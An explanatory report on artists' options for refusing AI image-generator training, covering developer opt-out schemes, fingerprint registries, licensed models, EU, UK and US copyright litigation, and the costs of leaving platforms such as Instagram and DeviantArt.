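Midjourney gives artists the fewest ways to opt out. It has not adopted the shared signal, and it does not disclose its crawlers' names, so artists can't disallow them by name in robots.txt. A rule disallowing all crawlers might cover them, but artists would then have to allow search engines by name.

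None of these schemes changes a model that already exists. The table compares them on the other four questions.

| Scheme | Who can use it | What they submit | Copies on other sites | Can outsiders check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning's registry | Anyone, while the site works | Selected pictures or a domain | Only those the artist finds | Only if the developer publishes its training data |
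| OpenAI's image form (2023) | Artists and other owners | Each picture with a description | No documented search for them | No |
| Media Manager (announced only) | Creators and owners | A list or description of their works | Planned | Never reached that point |
| Meta's form | Users in the EU, the UK and Norway | A short form, after logging in | No | No, though users report approval emails |
| Google-Extended | Whoever controls a website | A robots.txt entry | No | No |
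| X's Grok setting | X users | A changed setting | No | No |

In September 2025, Common Crawl published the full list of legal opt-out requests it had received, partly because many users of its archive didn't know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). The public list makes it harder for developers to claim they didn't know about the requests, but it doesn't prove that anyone honored them.

### Who should bear the work of refusing

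In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* that opt-outs fail as a way to govern AI. Many artists don't know that developers train on their work, and those who do face a slow opt-out process. Copies also spread to sites the artist has never heard of. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the law did not require developers to respect opt-outs, though they later added that EU copyright law might.

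Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the cost of the labour of opting out. If artists wanted to withdraw 100 million pictures and needed a minute for each, the work would take about 1.7 million hours. At $15 an hour, that comes to $25 million, around a quarter of what Stability AI had raised by then. Artists would do this work unpaid, for the benefit of a company that had used their pictures without asking. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the 40,000 refusals from individuals, fewer than one in 2,000 of the total, as a sign that the scheme had worked only where organisations acted for artists.

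The estimate of $25 million depends heavily on how the form works. If an artist has 500 pictures on one website, selecting them individually takes more than eight hours at the estimate's rate of a minute per picture, whereas registering the domain might take ten minutes. Better tools would therefore save much of the time, but they don't help artists who never hear of the scheme, and a good tool from one developer doesn't oblige others to offer one. Opting the same 500 pictures out with 20 developers, at a minute per picture for each, would take 167 hours. Spawning objected to separate opt-outs for each developer, saying that rightsholders couldn't keep up with them.

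Developers make a serious argument that asking first would be unworkable. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, filed the brief in the copyright cases against OpenAI but supports neither side. The cases concern language models, but pictures are probably harder to license than books, because books have the author's name on the cover and a picture's alt text may not name the artist.

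Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that seeking permission for each of the 2.3 billion English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B would cost a developer $575 million, at one minute per picture and $15 an hour, before any licence fees. Many of the pictures' creators would never reply. An opt-in rule would therefore force a developer that needed the whole web to give up, and the public would lose whatever its model could have done.

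An opt-out moves a lot of work from the developer to everyone else. Developers also do not need the whole web. Adobe assembled more than a billion training images without crawling it indiscriminately. Developers cannot practicably ask every unknown author for permission, but they can train on the work of authors they can identify.

### Honouring refusals at scale

The developers' case is stronger on refusals, because software can apply them with far less work than it takes people to request permission. *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a European Commission study that supports an EU-wide registry based on digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on the file's name or address.

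A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest. Suppose a fan saves the fox at half size and posts it on a forum. The copy's 64 digits might differ from the original's in two places, while an unrelated picture's would typically differ in about 32. A developer that treated any picture differing in five digits or fewer as a match would recognise the copy. One registration could then cover all seven copies of the fox, including the ones the painter doesn't know about. This version could still miss a tight crop or a mirror image.

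Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court’s Ruling on LAION* recommends checking for opt-outs when training starts as well as during collection. A developer could then drop a picture it had already stored. An honoured opt-out can therefore protect an old picture better than leaving the platform, because deleting an account doesn't remove the stored copy from training unless the developer checks for dead pages.

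The registry in the study would not decide who owns a work, so an impostor could register someone else's picture. A false refusal would do little damage, because the developer would lose only one picture out of a billion, but a false permission would put an unwilling artist's work into training. The British government also considered a registry as part of a wider opt-out plan, but shelved the plan after respondents warned that individual creators couldn't keep opting out across many platforms and copies.

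Fingerprints wouldn't help artists who never register, but if developers can recognise copies of an image automatically, they have little excuse for making artists find and submit each one.

### Models that train on licensed pictures

An opt-in scheme avoids these searches by starting with pictures whose owners have given permission. The best-known example is Firefly, which Adobe trained on pictures from its stock-picture agency, Adobe Stock, and on openly licensed and public-domain images. These sources involve different kinds of consent.

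Adobe Stock contributors agreed to a contract that allowed Adobe to use their pictures to develop its products. In 2023, some complained that they had signed it before Firefly existed and that nobody had asked them about training. They are in a similar position to an artist who joined Instagram in 2012, except that Adobe pays them. Photographers who released pictures under an open licence agreed to let strangers reuse them, often long before image generators were common. Using a public-domain painting doesn't require any artist's consent.

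A licence also records only the consent of the person who supplied the file. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some with Midjourney, because Adobe Stock accepted such pictures. The uploaders had agreed to Adobe's terms, but the artists whose work had trained Midjourney had not, so Firefly may have learned indirectly from those artists' work.

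Ed Newton-Rex left Stability AI in 2023 over its use of creators' work and founded Fairly Trained, which certifies developers that license their protected training data and refuses those that rely on fair use. According to a January 2024 Verge report, the first nine certified companies included the image company BRIA. Outside certification gives artists more assurance than a developer's word, but an auditor who reviews contracts may still miss a stolen picture that someone has uploaded as their own.

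Evidence on the quality of generators trained on licensed images is encouraging but old. In *CommonCanvas* (2023), Gokaslan and colleagues trained image generators on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, with captions written by another model. People rated the results about as highly as those from Stable Diffusion 2, which had far more training data. Ren and colleagues' model, trained on photographs, is also encouraging because it learned artists' styles from a few paintings each. Neither experiment shows whether a generator trained on a licensed collection can match the leading generators of late 2026. A smaller collection could also have gaps in rare subjects and recent fashions, which an average rating might not reveal.

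### How to share the money

*TokenTrace at CVPR 2026* (Collomosse, 2026) describes several experimental systems from Adobe Research that aim to trace generated pictures back to their sources. One, EKILA, matched each output to similar training pictures so that their creators could be paid. Later systems, including ProMark, rely on watermarks instead. BRIA already advertises payments to data owners based on their pictures' influence.

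This is harder in a large model, where Dai and Gifford found that removing any single artist usually changes an output very little. A system that paid artists according to the size of that change would pay almost nothing in total. It could instead divide a fixed fund according to the estimated effects, but small errors would then determine each artist's share. Suppose four artists share $60,000 and each has a true influence of 1.5 units, too small to measure accurately. If the estimates are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the artists receive nothing, $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, instead of $15,000 each. A system based on visual similarity, like EKILA, could also pay the wrong people, because the pictures that most resemble an output are often not the ones that shaped it.

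Developers can also pay artists without estimating influence. In 2023 Adobe paid Stock contributors a Firefly bonus based on how many approved pictures they had and how often customers had licensed them. Shutterstock set up a fund that pays contributors according to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. A developer could instead pay an agreed fee for each picture before training, or pay every artist the same amount.

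The rule for dividing a fund can matter more than the fund's size. In this invented example, Ada Finch has 500 pictures and 100 sales, Ben Moss has 100 pictures and 300 sales, and they share $1,200.

| Rule | Finch | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $600 | $600 |
| By number of pictures | $1,000 | $200 |
| By number of sales | $300 | $900 |
| Half by pictures, half by sales | $650 | $550 |

Paying by the picture rewards people who upload in bulk, including uploaders of AI-generated images. Paying by sales favours artists who were already popular with stock customers, whether or not the model learned much from them. Equal shares are simple but give people a reason to register twice. Under any of these rules an artist can check the sum, which is rarely possible with an influence score.

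An advance fee fits the idea of consent best, because the developer pays for permission and the artist can refuse. For most artists the fee would be low. A developer that spent $100 million on a billion pictures would pay ten cents for each, or $40 for a portfolio of 400. An artist who paints a subject few others paint could ask for more, but only if the developer couldn't take the same pictures from the web for free.

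## When the law makes an artist's refusal binding

In the European Union, a company generally has to respect an artist's refusal to allow training if the refusal takes the required form. In Britain, a company needs permission to train commercially even if the artist has said nothing, but it may avoid that requirement by training abroad. In the United States, an artist's refusal makes no legal difference if training counts as fair use.

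Where the artist posts the picture also matters. Meta can rely on the licence in its terms for pictures that artists post on Instagram. An outside developer who scrapes the same pictures has no such licence and needs an exception to copyright.

### The European Union's two exceptions for mining

Downloading a picture makes a copy, and copying normally requires the copyright owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining. The directive defines this mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations" (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

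Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as universities and museums, copy works for scientific research. Artists can't opt out of this exception. Article 4 lets anyone mine works, including companies, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For works on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable, for example in a robots.txt file.

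Suppose a university laboratory and a start-up both download the fox watercolour from a portfolio site that carries a valid reservation. The laboratory may use the picture for research, but no exception covers the start-up, so the painter can sue it or offer to sell it a licence. Without the reservation, both could use the picture without owing the painter anything.

Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, thinks scraping past a paywall can breach news publishers' rights. An artist could similarly argue that scrapers cannot lawfully copy a picture behind a login, even if it carries no reservation of rights.

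The law is less clear about the copy on a fan's blog. The directive refers to owners reserving the use of their works, so the painter could argue that one reservation covers every copy. A developer could answer that the law requires a reservation that software can detect, and that its software found none on the blog. The developer's argument is easier to apply, so it would be risky for an artist to assume that a reservation covers copies on other sites.

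A late reservation raises a similar problem, because Article 4 lets a developer keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. If a company downloaded the fox picture in March and the painter added a reservation in June, the March copy was lawful. The painter's best argument would be that a new training run in September makes new copies, to which the reservation applies.

### Kneschke v LAION

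Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, tested these rules by suing LAION, the non-profit whose list of image addresses helped train Stable Diffusion. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his photographs from the website of Bigstock, a stock-picture agency, to check whether it matched its caption. Bigstock's terms of use prohibited visits by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", as IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) reports. LAION argued that these terms weren't enough and that the site should have used robots.txt.

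The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024, holding that the research exception covered the download. It therefore didn't have to decide whether Bigstock's terms were a valid reservation, but suggested they probably were.

The photographer Robert Kneschke appealed, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled against him again on 10 December 2025. This time it held that both exceptions applied. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court found that a reservation in ordinary language was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*), so the ruling could still change.

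Because the research exception applied, even a perfect robots.txt file would not have made LAION's download unlawful. The regional court also held that publishing a free dataset is non-commercial whatever companies later do with it, according to the translation in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*. Artists can fairly object that this lets a non-profit do the collecting for commercial developers. But a company that trains on LAION's list of addresses has to download each picture itself and needs its own exception, so a valid reservation on the artist's site should still bind the company.

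European courts have disagreed about what form a reservation must take. The table draws partly on Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, which notes that the Dutch and Danish cases didn't concern AI training.

| Court | Date | View of the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Court of Hamburg | September 2024 | Ordinary language is probably enough, though the court did not have to decide |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | No single technical standard, but software must be able to detect and process it |
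| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban in a public web page's data policy can be enough |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg | December 2025 | Ordinary language was not enough in 2021 |

The last ruling leaves room for argument about pictures collected more recently. Software in 2026 can read a website's terms and recognize that they forbid training, which was much harder in 2021, and it would be odd for an AI company to claim otherwise. Still, artists who can use a robots.txt entry have little reason to rely on that argument. The Danish view would be more useful to those whose portfolio host doesn't allow one, so they have more reason to hope it prevails.

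### Like Company v Google

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet ruled on AI training. Its first case on generative AI is Like Company v Google, which a Hungarian news publisher brought over Google's chatbot Gemini. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, reports that the court's Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges but doesn't decide the case, delivered an opinion on 3 November. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation.

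Szpunar's opinion mainly concerns a chatbot that looks up news articles to answer questions. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) reports his view that this may break copyright rules. The claim depends on a special right of press publishers, which illustrators don't have. If a chatbot finds an illustrator's picture online and uses it as a reference image, the illustrator would have to rely on ordinary copyright.

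Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. He argues that training involves copying, but that the mining exception can apply. Exceptions to copyright must also pass a three-step test. They must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal sale and licensing of works, and must not unreasonably harm copyright owners. Szpunar does not think this test requires a narrower reading of the mining exception.

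If the judges agree, European artists who never reserved their rights will find it much harder to object to training. A reservation will become more valuable because it will be the main thing separating lawful from unlawful training. The judges could instead follow Szpunar's advice not to answer the training questions, and national courts would have to keep working them out. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the court to be cautious.

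### What the AI Act adds

Copyright law is territorial, so a developer can argue that European copyright doesn't apply to copies it makes in Texas. The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap by attaching conditions to selling a model in Europe. Article 53 requires companies that make general-purpose AI models, including large image generators, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover finding and respecting machine-readable reservations. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training takes place, although a preamble has less force than the articles.

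Article 53 also requires the public summaries of training content. The official template has large developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Even with a complete answer, the painter would learn only that a company had scraped a particular website, not whether it took the fox.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines don't go to artists. An artist who finds that a developer ignored a reservation can complain to the regulator, but the Act gives them no claim to compensation, so they would have to sue for it under copyright law. The duties also don't apply to a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on 20 watercolours.

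Companies that sign the copyright chapter of a voluntary code of practice promise to follow robots.txt and other suitable signals, and to accept complaints from rightsholders. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. The Commission then consulted on which other signals developers should recognise, and planned to publish a list of generally agreed ones. The consultation closed in January 2026. It isn't clear whether the Commission has settled on that list, so an artist can't assume that a less common signal, such as a tag in an image's metadata, will count.

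### The right to object under data-protection law

The form that lets European users object to Meta's AI training is based on data-protection law, not copyright. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh. Under Article 21, a person can object, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, so for now Meta can start without asking but must handle objections as they come in.

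Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as the painter's name, face and account details. A watercolour of a fox isn't normally information about the person who painted it, so the right to object doesn't cover artworks as such. If the painter also posts a portrait of a neighbour, the neighbour can object to the use of that picture because it shows their face. The painter owns the copyright in both pictures but may have no data-protection claim over either.

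A serious argument supports a wider reading. In Nowak (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's written exam answers were the candidate's personal data, partly because they reflected how that person thinks. A painter could say the same about a painting posted under their own name. The argument gets weaker once a developer has separated the painting from the name and given it a new caption, because the developer may no longer be able to tell whose it is.

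Meta's form is useful partly because artists don't have to show that their pictures are personal data. Meta says it accepts every objection, so an artist may get more from the form than the law clearly requires. With a developer that scraped the fox picture from a blog, the same artist would have to identify the company, find the picture, and then persuade the company that it is personal data.

### Britain's strict rule and its limited reach

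British law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial image generator in Britain on unlicensed pictures probably needs permission. In principle, this is better for artists than the EU's rule, because they don't need to know about robots.txt to be protected.

Getty Images' case against Stability AI showed that this protection may be worth little. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judge did not want anyone to think the court had decided that claim. In a follow-up ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she had the order record that Getty had fought its abandoned claims "all the way to closing submissions".

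Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering Stable Diffusion's weights for download. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. It accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy, but held that these weights were not one because the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" (quoted in DWF, 2025). Getty won only a limited part of its separate trade mark claim over its watermarks.

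The judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the weights can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, and Pinsent Masons reports that Getty took this argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid British copyright law by training abroad and offering the weights for download in Britain. If it loses, the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) will be right that companies can train elsewhere and British copyright law won't apply to them.

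A week after the High Court's judgment, a Munich court took a different view, holding that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised and that the mining exception didn't cover those copies. The two courts had different evidence, and neither ruling is final. But if the Munich court's reasoning also applies to pictures, an artist whose picture a generator has memorised would have a better claim in Germany than in Britain.

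The British government has spent two years deciding whether to change the law. In December 2024 it proposed an exception much like the EU's, with an opt-out. More than 10,000 people responded to the consultation, and only 3% supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. On 18 March 2026 the government published the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and said it no longer had a preferred option.

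Since then the government has mostly promised further work. In August, replying to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said it was reviewing how creators can control their work online and might consider a legal duty to disclose training data. It also said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee had to ask in a letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), which minister was now responsible for the subject. British artists therefore still have a strict rule, but they can seldom enforce it against a foreign developer.

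### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has fair use, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case, but no mining exception and no official way to reserve rights against one. A fair use needs no permission, so it is lawful even if the artist has refused. Courts weigh four factors, which the next table applies to a company that trained on the fox.

| Factor | The painter's argument | The developer's argument |
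|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | The company is commercial, and its model makes illustrations, as the painter does | Learning general patterns is a different purpose from showing people a picture |
| Nature of the work | A painting is creative, and copyright protects creative work most strongly | The painter had already published it |
| Amount used | The company copied the whole picture | Training needs the whole picture, and users don't normally see it |
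| Effect on the market | Generated pictures replace commissions, and the company avoided a licence fee | The model's pictures don't copy the fox, and competition is lawful |

The argument over the first factor depends largely on whether a court looks at the training or at what the model produces. Andy Warhol based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that this use served much the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, so the first factor favoured her. An illustrator can similarly argue that a generated fox in a children's magazine serves much the same purpose as the illustrator's own work. The developer will reply that the copying took place in training, before anyone requested the image.

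In June 2025, two judges in California ruled on training in cases about books. In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies. In Kadrey v Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He thought better evidence would often defeat a fair use defence. These rulings don't bind other courts, but developers were still relying on them in October 2026, in the New York cases against OpenAI.

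### The dispute over market harm

Artists can claim two kinds of market harm: losing the fee that the developer would have paid for a licence, and losing work to the pictures the model makes. The second loss can be much larger. In the earlier example, the licence fee for a whole portfolio was $40. An illustrator who loses five commissions at $500 each because clients generate their own pictures is $2,500 worse off.

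Developers say the argument about licence fees is circular. A company that uses a work without permission always avoids paying a fee, so if the missing fee counted as harm, no use could be fair. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted a version of this objection. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, replied in its brief in the OpenAI cases that robust markets for training licences already exist and that courts should consider harm to them. This reply is stronger for pictures than it might once have been, since Shutterstock sells training data and Adobe has paid its contributors.

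The developers' best argument about lost work is that copyright doesn't protect artists from competition. An artist who learns from the fox and then paints a badger may take the first painter's clients without infringing anything. Alsup compared authors' complaints about competing books to complaints about teaching schoolchildren to write well. The artists' best answer is Chhabria's, that no schoolchild can produce competing works in such numbers. A model can fill a market with cheap substitutes, but only because the developer copied the originals.

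Chhabria's answer seems better for illustration, where a client often needs a suitable picture more than one by a particular person. But a court will want evidence that the training caused the loss. A developer might cite Dai and Gifford's finding that removing one artist from a large training set changes most outputs very little. The developer could then argue that the illustrator would have lost the same five commissions to a model that had never trained on their pictures.

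In Campbell v Acuff-Rose, a 1994 case about a song parody, the Supreme Court said that judges should ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. That question covers copying from many artists, not only the one who sued. It fits the example of Ada Finch and Ben Moss, whose work had no measurable effect on the model separately but a large one together.

### The image-generator cases

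The court hearing the artists' main American case has not yet decided whether training an image generator is fair use. In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and they later added Runway. Their copyright claims against all four companies are going ahead, as is a claim against Midjourney under trade mark law. On 28 September 2026 Judge William Orrick postponed the main hearing for the second time that year, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The hearing is now due on 29 September 2027, and there is no trial date.

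At that hearing Orrick will consider whether the artists can represent a whole class and whether to decide any of the claims without a trial. If he approves a class that includes artists who haven't sued, they could share in a settlement. Orrick told the parties not to expect another postponement, but by the hearing more than four and a half years will have passed since the case began, and developers have already released several generations of models since then.

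Other cases are at earlier stages or concern narrower questions. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 pictures. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that these three companies asked the court in October to dismiss EVOX's claims. They argue that the training was fair use, that the models' outputs copy only a photographic "look", and that EVOX sued too late. American copyright claims generally must be filed within three years, but lawyers often dispute whether that period starts with the copying or with its discovery. An artist who waits for the Andersen case could therefore run out of time to sue separately.

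Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney. They have an advantage over most illustrators because their characters are easy to recognise in a generated picture. Midjourney wants the studios to disclose how they use AI themselves (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It has also tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringements. The studios answer that the ruling doesn't protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). If Midjourney's argument succeeds, artists could find it harder to hold a developer responsible for copies its users request.

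A 3D artist from Los Angeles sued Meta on a claim that avoids the question of market harm, accusing the company of removing copyright information, such as an artist's name, from works it used for training. A judge dismissed the suit but allowed the artist to file a corrected version, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

### What a legal step gives an artist that deletion does not

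Deleting an account removes one place where developers can collect an artist's pictures. It doesn't create a legal right or cancel any claim over copies a developer has already made. The steps that make a refusal legally binding differ between legal systems.

| System | Step | What the artist gains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Machine-readable reservation | Companies lose the mining exception for the pictures it covers | Does not bind research organisations, and may not cover copies elsewhere |
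| EU and UK | Objection to the use of personal data | Meta should leave the user's posts out of future training | Does not clearly cover artworks, or posts by other people |
| UK | None needed | Commercial training in Britain already requires permission | May not reach training abroad |
| US | Copyright registration | Access to court and to fixed damages | Worth little if training is fair use |

A reservation of rights is the closest thing to a binding refusal, and it lets the artist stay visible. It works best on a site the artist controls. On Instagram, the artist can't edit robots.txt, and Meta will claim a licence anyway. A European artist who moves their work from Instagram to a portfolio site with a reservation gains more than one who only deletes the account, because developers who crawl the new site will need permission. That includes Meta, unless the artist has granted it permission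 through some other terms.

In the United States, registering a picture with the Copyright Office makes an artist's refusal more expensive to ignore if the artist later wins in court, though registration doesn't itself notify developers of the refusal. The owner of an American work has to register it before suing. An artist who registered before the infringement began, or within three months of publication, can also ask for statutory damages, usually between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For ten registered paintings that each count as a separate work, the ordinary range would be $7,500 to $300,000. An artist who registered too late has to prove actual losses or the developer's profits. If the loss were a licence fee of ten cents a picture, damages for ten paintings might be one dollar.

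With statutory damages, the artist also doesn't have to prove how much each painting contributed to the model, which is rarely possible with current attribution methods. The Anthropic settlement shows how much registration can matter. It covered only books whose owners had registered them in time, so other authors whose books were in the same pirated library got nothing from it.

An artist who plans to delete an account should first save the original files and the dates and web addresses of the posts. Any later claim will depend on showing what was online, where, and when a developer could have copied it, and deleting the account can destroy the easiest proof.

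## What leaving costs artists, and what happens when many leave together

Artists who close their Instagram accounts immediately start losing the clients who would have found them there. Saving the original files protects a legal claim but doesn't replace those clients. Any effect on image generators comes later and depends partly on how many others leave.

### What artists did in autumn 2026

CNN interviewed more than a dozen artists for a report that BNN Bloomberg carried on 26 November. Some had stopped posting or were thinking of leaving Meta's platforms. Others had turned to Patreon and Substack, where subscribers can pay creators directly. The artists worried about Meta's planned commercial terms, which would have let it crawl business users' own websites, and about AI-generated art taking their customers.

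Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted all her Facebook pages in November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. She kept Instagram but changed her business account to a personal one, deleted most of the posts and removed every outside link. She did this specifically in response to the planned terms, but Meta can still train on anything she left public.

Megan Wimberley, the founder of Cowgirl Artists of America in Oklahoma, began deleting all her Meta accounts. On 22 October she called for a "Meta blackout", in which artists would post nothing from 30 October, when the terms were due to take effect, until 6 November. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) quotes her view that Meta's platforms are now "more about free licensing to train their AI" than about social media. An artist loses much less by joining a blackout than by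 leaving, but also withholds much less. Someone who posts 50 pictures a year would hold back about one, and might post it the following week.

No reliable count of the departures seems to exist. Nicole McKay of the Guild of Artists and Artisans told CNN that many American artists had begun removing their accounts. Many had also posted goodbye messages that cited Meta's politics, so counting those messages wouldn't show how many left because of AI.

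### The move to Cara in 2024

Artists had turned away from Instagram once before, in 2024. Creative Bloq's *Artists threaten to leave Instagram in droves over AI art training* reports that Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, confirmed that year that the company trained its image generator on Instagram pictures. Many artists joined Cara, a social app that bans AI-generated work and puts a NoAI tag on every upload. Deseret News' *Artists on Instagram are leaving the platform in droves* (2024), citing the Washington Post, reports that Cara grew from about 40,000 to 650,000 users within a week.

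Joining Cara didn't require anyone to leave Instagram, and the figure of 610,000 newcomers doesn't show how many were still posting on Cara a year later. Instagram had roughly two billion users at the time, so it would have lost about 0.03% of them if all the newcomers had closed their Instagram accounts. *Artists flee Instagram for new app Cara* reports a warning from Ben Zhao, one of the creators of Glaze, that several such apps had attracted users with promises they didn't keep, and that some platforms for artists had turned into "AI farms".

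Meta kept training on public posts. It paused its plans for European users' posts that June because Ireland's data-protection regulator asked it to, then went ahead in the EU in 2025. In 2026 Meta's platforms were still many artists' main way of finding clients, according to InternetUA.

### What an artist gives up

Suppose Instagram brings an illustrator six commissions a year at $500 each. If half of those clients would find the illustrator some other way, leaving costs $1,500 a year. At the earlier price of ten cents a picture, a developer would pay $40 to train on a portfolio of 400, so on money alone it makes more sense for the illustrator to stay. A painter who sells through a gallery might lose almost nothing by leaving.

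Leaving probably hurts artists most at the start of their careers, because they have few clients who would follow them elsewhere. They are also among the artists with the best technical reason to leave, since a model may not yet have been trained on enough of their pictures to imitate their style when a prompt names them. Patreon and Substack don't fully solve this problem, because they work better for artists who already have an audience than for those who still need to find one.

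Artists can also lose credit for their work. When a fan reposts the fox and tags the painter, new admirers can follow the tag to the painter's account, unless the painter has deleted it. Nancy Chen, a Canadian ceramicist, posts videos of herself making the pieces she sells and worries that they will be useful for training AI. But the videos also help convince buyers that a person made the work, and she would lose that evidence if she removed them.

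Impersonators can stay on a platform after the artist they copy leaves. Fake profiles have sold versions of Matty Burnham's watercolours. If he left, people who followed those profiles would have no genuine account to compare them with, and he would be less likely to notice new fakes. Artists can still register their copyright and ask Meta to take copies down, as Isaiah Steinfeld, a board member of the American design association AIGA, told CNN.

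A compromise is to keep the account name, delete the pictures and leave a note saying where to find the artist. Waldron did a version of this in which she removed the links to her website. This protected the site better but made it harder for customers to follow her there.

### What happened on DeviantArt

The best evidence of how artists respond to training comes from DeviantArt, which had more than 75 million members by 2023. On 11 November 2022 the site launched an image generator called DreamUp and made every member's work available for training by default. Artists protested, and two days later DeviantArt reversed the default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) examined how much artists posted before and after the launch.

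Lin, an economist at the University of Toronto, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 who made crafts such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. No one in either group appeared to use AI. Digital artists had more to fear from image generators, which can easily produce a digital painting but can't make a wooden box. The comparison covered every month from January 2021 to December 2023.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose digital artists posted 100 works before the launch and 75 after it, while craft artists went from 100 to 95. Whatever caused the craft artists' fall probably affected everybody on the site, so digital artists would have posted about 95 works without the launch. Their 75 is 21% less than that. Lin's main estimate uses a model of this form:

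$$\mathbb{E}[\text{works}_{it}]=\exp\left(\beta\,\text{Post}_t\,\text{Digital}_i+\delta_i+\delta_t\right)$$

$\text{works}_{it}$ is the number of works that artist $i$ posted in month $t$. $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after the launch and 0 before it, and $\text{Digital}_i$ is 1 for digital artists and 0 for craft artists. $\delta_i$ accounts for how much each artist usually posts, and $\delta_t$ for anything that affected all artists in a given month. Lin estimated $\beta$ at −0.24, which means a 21% fall in works posted, since $e^{-0.24}$ is about 0.79. Artists had been posting an average of 1.43 works a month, so this is a fall of three to four works a year.

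The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated fall was 12% in an ordinary linear model, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Estimates ranged from 10% to 19% in versions that limited the influence of artists with extreme values.

Lin also followed 1,467 artists who had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists in this group posted 24% less on DeviantArt than the comparison predicted, but only 6% less on Instagram, a difference that could easily be chance. They seem to have kept making art but withheld some of it from the site that had angered them. Meta later confirmed that it trained on Instagram pictures, so much of the art they kept off DeviantArt may have been used to train a different generator.

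The artists who posted less did not selectively hold back their best work, and highly rated artists didn't withdraw more than others. About 11% of the artists in the wider sample had adopted AI, and the adopters who were already on the site before DreamUp increased their posting by 55% to 60%.

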